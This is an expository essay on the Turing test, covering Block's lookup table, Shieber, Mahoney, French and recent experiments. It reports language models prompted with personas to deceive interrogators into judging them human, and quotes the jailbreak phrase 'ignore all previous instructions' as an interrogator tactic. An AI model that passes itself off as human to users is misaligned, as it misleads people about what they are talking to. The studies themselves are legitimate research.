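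Turing points out that teachers already use a version of the game. In an oral examination, they ask questions to check whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagines examining a machine on a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick, the cheerful Dickens character, wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day rather than a special one like Christmas.

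Turing argued that we accept answers like these as evidence that a student understands poetry, so we need a reason to reject them from a machine. This does not prove that the machine understands poetry. Jefferson had called artificial signs of feeling "an easy contrivance", which Turing took to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet. No recording could get through that conversation, but a lookup-table machine with a stored reply to every possible conversation is a harder case.

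The strength of this reply depends on the questions. An examiner will learn a lot about a student's understanding of poetry by following up each answer and moving to cases the student can't have prepared for, but very little by making small talk.

### The forecast for the year 2000

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion bits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes of questions. The machine would therefore win at least 30 percent of the time. A billion bits is 125 megabytes. At two bytes each, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 6,500 times as much. Turing also expected that by the end of the century, people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

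Some people have treated 30 percent as the pass mark. In 2014, the University of Reading announced on this basis that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) call the 30 percent pass mark a misinterpretation. They read the figure as only a forecast of progress, and say a machine passes if interrogators identify it no more reliably than they identify the man in the game between a man and a woman. They also cite Turing's 1952 remark that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass.

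Thirty percent would also be a very low threshold. In a recent experiment, ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitates a psychotherapist by following hand-written rules, won 27 percent of its five-minute games against one group of interrogators.

### Language models against people

That result comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in the journal PNAS in May. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

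The interrogator chatted with a human and a program in side-by-side windows, knowing there was one of each. Both witnesses tried to seem human. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the programs waited before replying, with longer waits for longer messages. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which witness they thought was human, how confident they were, and why.

The language models received one of two prompts, which are written instructions that a model reads before the conversation. The basic prompt instructed the model to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human. It also included the rules given to participants, some recent news, and facts that the human witnesses would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.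 Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two main models because they did best in earlier trials of five prompts and seven models.

The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the human, in percent, over 1,023 games.

| Program | Students | Prolific participants | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
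| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, over the real person, nearly three times out of four. Llama 3.1 with the persona also passed, because interrogators did not identify the human significantly more often than chance. With the basic prompt, both models failed with the students, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

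A pass at 50 percent is hard to establish, because interrogators who weren't paying attention would produce the same figure. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators correctly rejected it in 77 percent of games, so they weren't just guessing. A small experiment can also miss a real difference. Llama's 45 percent among students comes from 108 games and would fit a true rate between about 36 and 55 percent, so the students may have been slightly better than chance at spotting it. Neither guessing nor a small sample would plausibly explain GPT-4.5's 73 percent.

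Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 Prolific participants, who could not stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, Llama 3.1 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Interrogators again could not reliably tell the human from either language model.

With Prolific participants alone, Llama had won 65 percent of the shorter games and ELIZA had won 27 percent. Llama's overall figure for the shorter games looks the same as its figure for the longer ones only because it includes the students. The extra time may therefore have helped the interrogators somewhat, although Llama's drop is small enough to be chance.

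### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games, asking about the witness's day or job, for example. In half of the games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19 percent, and in 13 percent they tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the chat window. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. (Many games involved more than one kind of question.)

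Hardly any of this resembles Turing's oral examination. A typical conversation had eight messages, as many as his exchange about the sonnet. A skilled examiner could have used them to follow up one difficult point, but most interrogators just chatted.

The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense, said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", which is a phrase meant to make a model drop its role, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried these tactics, and Jones and Bergen note that those who did may just have been better interrogators. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. People have written so much about being in love, or about the wind on their face, that a model can easily imitate such descriptions.

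The students did better than the Prolific participants with almost every kind of question. They asked more about logic and mathematics, and they could check whether a witness knew campus slang or where to have lunch. Even so, most of them picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student.

Interrogators mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typing error, in 27 percent of their explanations, and the flow of the conversation in 23 percent. Some wrote that they could just tell. Interrogators were most often correct when they cited how directly a witness handled questions or what it didn't know. One judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that any AI should know.

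### Matching the interrogator's idea of a human

Jones and Bergen explain the 73 percent result by arguing that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and how poorly it fits their idea of an AI. A program can do better than a real person on both counts, much as an actor can seem more like a typical detective than most detectives do. If the test measured how human a witness is, no program could beat real humans at it.

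This also explains many of ELIZA's wins. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. They had a reasonable idea of how a modern chatbot behaves, and ELIZA didn't match it. The best evidence for this reading is that interrogators picked ELIZA about as often as GPT-4o, even though only GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs.

Turing imagined interrogators asking about poems, sums and chess. Computers are now so good at these that skill is no longer a sign of being human, and may even count against a witness. In UC San Diego's statement about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing how much they knew. The same program could get a different score if people's idea of an AI changes again.

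### Judges, time and prompts

Critics have long said that the test depends on who asks the questions. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls it a test of the observer's gullibility. The paper cites Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who argued in 1995 that the test was a harmful goal for computing because a program would have to "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble" to pass.

Jones and Bergen partly accept this, since ELIZA's wins suggest that some interrogators were gullible or inattentive. But they reply that the reasons people gave often involved quite complicated assumptions about humans and machines. They also found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made people more accurate. However, participants reported this knowledge themselves, and knowing something about chatbots does not make someone an expert at exposing them. Jones and Bergen suggest testing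 experts in AI or psychology, offering rewards for correct answers and letting interrogators practise. Using ordinary people does follow Turing, who said in 1952 that the interrogators should not be experts on machines.

The time limit is a more serious concern, because an experiment without one had the opposite result. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 three-player games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, in which interrogators could ask questions for as long as they liked. The interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in 97 percent of games. In another 37 games between a man and a woman, they identified the man only 43 percent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed badly by the comparison Turing originally described.

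The length of the games alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The games with GPT-4-Turbo lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as the 15-minute games in which GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 passed, and Temtsin and colleagues found that longer games did not make correct answers more likely. The model and its instructions are a better explanation. Temtsin and colleagues' prompt asked for formal language, no more than two sentences, and frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. Nobody has shown how a stronger model would do in conversations of an hour or more, which Jones and Bergen agree would be a harder test.

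Changing the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36 to 73 percent. GPT-4 had played a similar character in an earlier, two-player study by Jones and Bergen. Temtsin and colleagues compared that character to Eugene Goostman and suggested it might explain the study's result. People make allowances for a foreign teenager's English, and they may do the same for a bored young person's short, careless messages.

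Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a model without any would fail simply because it would say it was an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into the weights, which would make the prompt unnecessary. This is a good answer to the complaint that the prompt makes the pass illegitimate. Jones and Bergen concede, though, that the models did not work out how to seem human on their own, even when told that this was the task.

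They also argue that superficial tricks can't be enough to win, because the program has to seem more human than the person in the other window. This argument is weaker, because if interrogators decide largely on style, a program with a better style can win as long as the rest of its answers are good enough. The human witnesses had no instructions about style, and Jones and Bergen suggest that these witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

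GPT-4.5 had the same weights with both prompts, so whatever it had learned about the world from its training was available in both cases. The difference between 36 and 73 percent must therefore come from how it presented itself. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* accepts that models have now passed the test as Turing first conceived it, but treats this as one of many pieces of evidence about how intelligent chatbots are. Jones and Bergen take the same view.

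### Captions, colours and eye movements

Machines can imitate more than conversation. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, compared people and AI models on six tasks. It appeared as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study under a different title in October 2026. The researchers first collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models. In most of the tests, a judge then read or looked at one answer and decided whether it came from a human or a machine. The preprint reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges.

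Three tasks involved language: writing a caption for a picture, responding to a word with the first word that comes to mind, and holding a conversation. The other three involved vision: naming the main colour of a picture, naming three things in it, and moving the eyes across it. For the last task, the AI models predicted where a person would look. The researchers also trained simple programs to act as judges. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The averages give human and machine answers equal weight, so guessing would average 50%.

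| Task | Human answers, human judges | Machine answers, human judges | Average, human judges | Average, trained program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captions | 67 | 46 | 56.5 | 77.5 |
| Word association | 58 | 47 | 52.5 | Higher than people |
| Conversation | 66 | 47 | 56.5 | 66 |
| Colours | 55 | 61 | 58 | Lower than people |
| Objects | 53 | 63 | 58 | 81 |
| Eye movements | 63 | 50 | 56.5 | 79.5 |

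The human judges did only a little better than guessing on every task. The team tested GPT-4o on all six tasks and found it close to indistinguishable from people on each. However, the eye-movement result is weak evidence about the models. When the researchers placed eye movements over the wrong picture as a check, judges did no better than chance. People evidently can't tell whether someone's eye movements fit a picture, so a model can pass without producing realistic ones.

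A model that gives better answers is not always a better imitator. The captioning model GIT scored higher than another model, BLIP, on the standard measures of caption quality, but judges more often mistook BLIP's captions for human ones. This fits Jones and Bergen's finding that seeming human differs from being capable.

In the conversation task, judges only read finished transcripts. The team also ran a live version, in which a judge questioned a human and GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. The judges were right every time. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question on the grounds that it was an AI program, and the judges could choose personal or technical questions that exposed it. The length and timing of its messages may also have helped them. The team ran another 188 trials with a smaller Llama model without its safeguards. The 28 judges in these trials made some mistakes, though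 they became more accurate as the conversation went on.

Someone who can ask questions therefore has an advantage over someone who only reads the answers, as Turing's oral examination would suggest. Zhang and colleagues also gave the language tests to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones. This is some evidence that Jones and Bergen's interrogators would have done better if they had been specialists.

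The trained programs found differences that most people missed. The caption program judged only the wording, without access to the picture. Part of the programs' advantage came from training on thousands of labelled examples. When the researchers gave them only as many examples as they had given a group of people, the people did better on captions and about equally well on conversations.

The clearest case is Blenderbot, an early chatbot from Meta. Judges took it for human in 67 percent of its conversations with other AI programs, compared with 64 percent for real conversations between two people. The trained program, which judged one sentence at a time, detected Blenderbot more easily than any other model in the conversation task.

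## What passing the test can and cannot show about the inside of a machine

An interrogator in a Turing test sees only the machine's replies, and very different mechanisms can produce the same replies. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme example, a machine that passes by looking up everything it says.

### Block's lookup-table machine

If the test lasts an hour, people can type only so much, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's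 next message, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

The machine would pass, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. If the interrogator says that a woman dropped a glass onto a pillow, the machine correctly replies that the glass is probably fine, but only because a programmer knew about pillows. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on somebody else's intelligence. Unlike the person at the other end of a radio, who hears the question, Block's programmers did all their thinking before the conversation began.

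Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator might type. The table has this capacity. If it isn't intelligent, intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its replies. A response, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

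Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the disagreement over the Turing test with an analogy. A boy can fake a cold by coughing, because a cold is a hidden cause of coughing, but he can't fake fluency by speaking perfect Italian for an hour, because speaking like that is what fluency is. Defenders of the test think intelligence is like fluency, and critics think it is like a cold. Whoever is right about intelligence, a world model is like a cold, because it is by definition inside the machine. Passing the test can therefore only be evidence of a world model, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the replies.

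### Why the table cannot exist

Block estimated the size of the table. He supposed that English has 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation has room for 100 of them. That makes 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He argued that the table only has to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case. This is a good reply to someone who offers a definition, but someone who wants to know how an actual machine works can ignore machines that cannot exist.

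Shieber worked out how long a conversation must be to rule out the table. He assumed that the accessible universe stores bits as densely as physics could allow, and rounded the total up to 10^200 bits. English carries about 1 bit per character, so an interrogator who types n characters has about 2^n conversations to choose from. This number exceeds 10^200 once n reaches about 670 characters, or about 140 words, so even a table as large as the universe could not cover every conversation of that length. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, 4,000 characters would still be enough to rule out the table.

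A table needs a reply for everything the interrogator might type, but a test samples only a few of these inputs. To generalize from the sample, Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another by answering random questions. Each further question reduces the chance of a false result. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning. If an interrogator tries 100 of them at random, the chance that the machine does well on more than three quarters is at most about 1 in 500. With 1,000 tries, it is at most about 1 in 10^27.

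The weak point of this argument is that it assumes random choice, but interrogators do not choose evenly from everything someone could type. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, most of them made small talk, so the results are much weaker evidence of how the programs would handle other subjects.

Shieber also warns that a test convinces only the person who asks the questions. A company can publish an impressive transcript in which the questioner stayed on topics the program handles well. A six-line program can pass two tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other, so that each judge is talking to a person.

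### The calculation for a language model

Llama 3.1, one of the models that passed in Jones and Bergen's experiment, has 405 billion weights, or about 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits per weight. A typical conversation in the experiment had eight messages, four of them from the interrogator. If we assume each of those four has 60 characters, the interrogator types 240 characters. At about 1 bit per character, this allows roughly 2^240, or 10^72, different conversations.

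Even if each reply took only one bit to store, the weights could cover fewer than one in 10^59 of these conversations. A table of this size could cover only about the first 43 characters, which is less than the interrogator's first message. Some messages are much more predictable than average, so a table of replies to "hi, how are you" and similar openings would often contain a reply to the first message. It would fail soon afterwards unless the interrogator kept to the most common remarks.

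So Llama 3.1 must generalise, which means computing suitable replies to conversations that nobody stored in it. People who know how language models work already know that they compute their replies, but an interrogator could infer this from the conversation and the machine's size alone.

A machine that handles 10^72 conversations with about 10^13 bits has to treat many of them alike, but this does not show that it has a model of the world, because it can group conversations by almost anything. ELIZA groups them by keyword. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, ELIZA finds the word "father" and asks what else comes to mind when they think of their father. The program takes about 200 lines of code and can reply to any sentence. It generalises, though badly, without representing anything about fathers. The networks trained on taxi routes generalised very well and still had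 no coherent map of Manhattan.

Block also anticipated machines of this kind. He suggested combining a fairly small table with tricks like ELIZA's, and pointed out that the result would only have to do as well as an ordinary person, who misreads questions and gets bored. Shieber's calculation does not rule out such a hybrid. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and accepts that another argument against the test may succeed.

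One remedy is to measure the size of the machine as well as its performance. Stoica points out in *Turing Test, Easy to Pass; Human Mind, Hard to Understand* that a program with a copy of the judging procedure could pass any finite test by generating every possible answer until one is accepted. Stoica proposes comparing the lengths of programs that pass the same test. The shorter program would contain a better account of the human mind, just as Newton's laws are a shorter and better account of a cannonball's flight than a table of trajectories. This comparison would count against large tables, but a program can also be short because it has good rules about wording.

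Block describes another machine that needs no enormous table. It calculates the paths of all the particles in a person's body and types whatever that body would type. Block also doubts that this machine is intelligent. But if the person's brain represents which objects will fall, the simulated brain has the same structure, and the machine uses it to produce its replies. This machine would therefore have a world model by the structural definition. Someone who agrees with Block about both machines has to treat whether a machine has a world model and whether it is intelligent as separate questions.

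### Would a perfect text predictor pass?

Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues that perfect prediction of text would be enough to pass the Turing test. He starts from a distribution P, which gives the probability that people would produce any given string of text. He assumes that the human witness and the judge both talk according to P, so they would answer any question in the same way. He also assumes that the judge uses P to assess answers, and so notices an answer that people would be unlikely to give.

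Let q be the conversation so far, ending in a question, and let a be a possible answer. A machine that can compute P for any text can also compute how likely a person is to give that answer:

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

Suppose the conversation up to "What happened to the glass?" has a probability of 10^−40, and the same conversation followed by "It broke" has a probability of 10^−41. A person would then answer "It broke" one time in ten, and the machine gives that answer equally often. Its answers have exactly the same distribution as the human's, so the judge can only guess.

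Mahoney argues that dropping either assumption makes the test easier for the machine. If people differ in how they talk, the judge has to allow for variation, so the machine doesn't have to match this particular witness. If the judge overlooks unlikely answers, some of the machine's mistakes go unnoticed.

The argument holds in the ideal case, but real conditions differ from it in several ways. P must describe what people type when they are trying to prove that they are human, but most training text is something else. Even a model that predicted web pages perfectly would need a prompt that set up the test conversation. The judge may also know things that are not in the conversation. If the judge and the human witness can both see that it is raining, a perfect predictor of text can only guess the weather from how often it rains. Finally, P may be too hard to compute, as with the files that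 have a hidden seed.

### How a machine can beat real people

The converse is false, because a machine can win without predicting people well. Mahoney, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), compares three distributions of answers: L for the human, M for the machine, and J for what the judge expects a human to say. An answer x surprises the judge by log2(1/J(x)) bits, which is also its code length if J is the predictor. The average surprise at the human's answers is

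H_J(L) = Σ L(x) log2(1/J(x))

and the average for the machine, H_J(M), uses M(x) in place of L(x). The machine wins when H_J(M) is smaller than H_J(L), meaning that the judge finds the machine's answers more probable for a human than the human's own.

Suppose the judge asks how someone's day is going. Sixty percent of people give a short, casual reply and the rest give a longer, careful one. The machine always gives the short reply. The table shows the judge's average surprise in bits.

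| What the judge expects | Human | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% short replies (correct) | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 90% short replies (mistaken) | 1.42 | 0.15 |

The machine wins even when the judge's expectations are exactly right, because it always gives the most likely reply and people sometimes don't. The machine's advantage is much larger when the judge is mistaken. A machine that copied people perfectly would only tie. But the winning machine fails as a text predictor because it gives longer replies a probability of zero, which means no code based on its probabilities could store one.

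Mahoney's result may explain why GPT-4.5 with its persona beat real people so often. Interrogators may have thought a human was more likely to write its short, slangy messages than the messages the human witnesses actually wrote. This is an inference, since Jones and Bergen did not measure how probable the interrogators found each answer, but it agrees with their explanation of the wins. If it is correct, the wins beyond 50 percent are evidence of the interrogators' mistakes, not of additional knowledge in the model.

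### Can typed questions expose a lack of experience?

With practice, interrogators could correct their ideas about style, but it is less clear whether any typed question could show that a machine has never lived in the world. Mahoney claims that anything people can test in words can also be learned from words. For example, a blind person can say that the sky is blue because somebody told them. Learning to swim or to recognise a face takes more than words, but no typed question can test those skills.

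French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, argues that only a machine that has experienced the world as people have could pass. French would ask witnesses "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on associations that people are not aware of using. Some ask for ratings of invented names, such as "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a teddy bear or a glamorous film star. People find "Flugblogs" a terrible name for a cereal because it faintly reminds them of "ugly", "thug" and "blob". "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it also suggests "cuddly". Other questions combine ordinary things, such as how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. The interrogator asks a group of people the same questions beforehand, then picks as the human the witness whose ratings are closer to the group's average.

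French accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thought the test was too narrow. He compared it to a test of flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on radar. A helicopter would fail even though it can fly. Likewise, a machine that rates "Flugblogs" strangely may still be intelligent, or have a good model of the world.

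Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied with a simple program that counted how often words occurred near each other on about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly", it looked for words beginning with "Flu" near "actress", "accountant" and "bear". On a scale from 1 to 10, the name scored 1 for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a comedy and 10 for a teddy bear, which is the order French had given.

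The same program did worse when French and Labiouse (2001) gave it new questions in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*. It rated lawyers as slightly more like kangaroos than like slimeballs, while a group of students put slimeballs near the top. It also rated "John" as the best name for a mother, because "mother" and "father" tend to occur in the same places. They added that even a much better program could still be caught, because an expert interrogator could try out all her questions on it beforehand and keep only those it got wrong.

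French later became less certain. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), he asked readers to put their palms together, fold down both middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and try to separate each of the other pairs of fingers. The ring fingers won't part. A computer without hands could not try this, but French accepted that someone would probably post the answer online, where a program could find it. He also thought that recordings of millions of people's lives might let a machine form associations like ours. Later that year, in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he still expected no machine to pass an unrestricted test in the foreseeable future, because there would always be more such quirks to ask about. But he accepted that machines could come to understand things in their own way by building and using internal representations, and he recommended abandoning the test.

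Recent models have most of the associations that Turney's program lacked. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* found that GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely match people's ratings of how similar pairs of things are. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* found that GPT-4 closely reproduces which colours people associate with which ideas. The study attributes this to learning from images as well as text, which weakens its support for Mahoney.

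Models still differ from people where French would expect them to. In *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, four models rated 385 words for how strongly they involve the senses and the body. Their ratings followed people's moderately well, and newer models came closer, but the match was generally weaker than for other properties of words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 models, two psychology experiments in which people list the properties of a concept. The models consistently connected abstract ideas to experience differently from people. The study also found features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, inner states and social life, so a model may represent something about these dimensions even though its answers differ from ours.

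French's scoring rule can mistake a model for the human because it favors the witness whose ratings are closest to the group's average, and individual people are rarely average. If a person's ratings typically differ from that average by 2 points and a model's by 1, the model is judged to be the human. The study of similarity ratings found that models had trouble reproducing the differences between individuals. This failing would help them under French's rule, just as always giving the most likely reply helped the machine in Mahoney's example.

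Mahoney seems right that someone could put the answer to any single typed question into words, but French is right that nobody has written down all the answers. It therefore matters whether a model can infer the missing ones. A model that had never read about the finger experiment might predict its result from descriptions of how the tendons in the hand are connected. That would be some evidence of a partial model of the hand, whereas repeating French's answer would show only that the model had read it.

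Neither result would settle whether the model's words are grounded. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models have no grounding of their own and exploit the grounding that people have already put into text. Someone who thinks words can get their reference from other people would describe the same process as grounding. The two sides could agree that every answer in a transcript was perfect and still disagree about whether the model's words were grounded.

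### Stronger tests

Harnad's Total Turing Test, described in *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem*, requires a robot that can do everything a person can do with language and with a body, so that we cannot tell the two apart. The robot would have to pick up the right glass as well as talk about it. A pass would show that its words are connected to objects through its senses and movements, which is what Harnad means by grounding. He considers the test immune to the Chinese Room argument, although Searle had rejected the similar robot reply. Harnad accepts that no such test can guarantee a mind.

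Block argued that a table could in principle control a robot too, since eyes with limited resolution can receive only a finite number of images in a given time. The objection that the table would be too large is even stronger for a robot. By LeCun's figure, the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes, or 16 million bits, per second. Even if only one bit in 10,000 were unpredictable, a table the size of the universe would run out of entries in less than half a second.

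A test may not need a robot to reveal that a machine has no body. French (2000) argued in *Peeking behind the screen* that typed questions can detect even physical differences, as in the finger experiment. If so, an expert could use them to test much of what Harnad wants to test, though not whether the machine can pick up a glass.

Expert interrogators would make the test harder to pass. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) describes an ideal judge who knows how likely a human and a machine are to produce each token, and adds up the evidence until the odds reach 10 to 1. The number of tokens this takes is roughly ln(10) divided by the machine's excess loss, the part of its prediction loss due to wrong probabilities. Halving the excess therefore doubles the number of tokens the judge needs. Liu estimated an excess of 0.14 per token for GPT-4, in natural-logarithm units, so an ideal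 judge would need only about 16 tokens. Liu also calculated, from the results of an online game with two-minute chats, that ordinary people gather evidence 5 to 14 times more slowly. These figures are rough, partly because Liu had to estimate GPT-4's loss from its probable training cost.

But Liu's ideal judge could become excellent at detecting machines by noticing how often a witness uses commas, while learning almost nothing about whether machines can track a glass. To learn about world models, an interrogator needs to ask questions that are hard to answer without keeping track of a situation.

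Suppose Ana holds a glass of water, Ben a glass of milk and Carla an empty glass. The interrogator describes 30 swaps, choosing at random which two people exchange glasses each time, and asks who would get water on their head if all three tipped their glasses over themselves. There are 3^30, or about 200 trillion, possible sequences of swaps, more than the number of bits in Llama 3.1's weights, but they lead to only six arrangements of the glasses. A random swap moves the water two times out of three, so a machine that misses one swap and tracks the rest correctly will be right only one time in three, no better than guessing.

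Shieber's formula works well here because the interrogator can choose the sequences at random. To test whether the machine's answers are coherent, the interrogator can also describe two different series of swaps that end in the same arrangement, continue both in the same way and check that the answers agree. An unexpected event, such as Ben drinking whatever he is holding, works like the detours in the taxi experiment. Jones and Bergen's preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), has a category for questions about invented scenarios or games, but interrogators rarely asked them.

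A long run of correct answers would show that the machine combines all the swaps correctly, but not how. The machine might update the arrangement after every swap, or go back through the whole list only when asked. A model that reasons in writing could keep the arrangement in notes that the interrogator never sees. The answers also cannot show whether the machine used one general rule or thousands of local ones, which is why researchers had to look inside Othello-GPT to find out.

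Such questions also work poorly in a Turing test. Most people would lose track of the glasses well before the thirtieth swap, so perfect answers would reveal the machine, as they would on Turing's arithmetic problems. An interrogator who wants to find out about a world model should therefore count the correct answers instead of trying to tell which witness is human.

The table applies to a pass in a typical five-minute conversation by typed messages.

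| Property | What a pass shows | Better evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanlike style | The machine fits the interrogators' idea of a human, which may be mistaken | Judges who have practised on many labelled examples |
| Generalisation | Strong evidence if the machine is too small to store the conversations, but only for the kinds of question asked | Questions drawn at random from a wide range |
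| Partial world model | Weak evidence, because shallower rules can handle most small talk | New situations that require a tracked state, followed by probes and interventions |
| Grounding | Very little, because people can agree on every reply and still disagree about what connects words to things | For Harnad, the Total Turing Test; for those who accept reference through other people's words, the history of the training text and what training rewarded |
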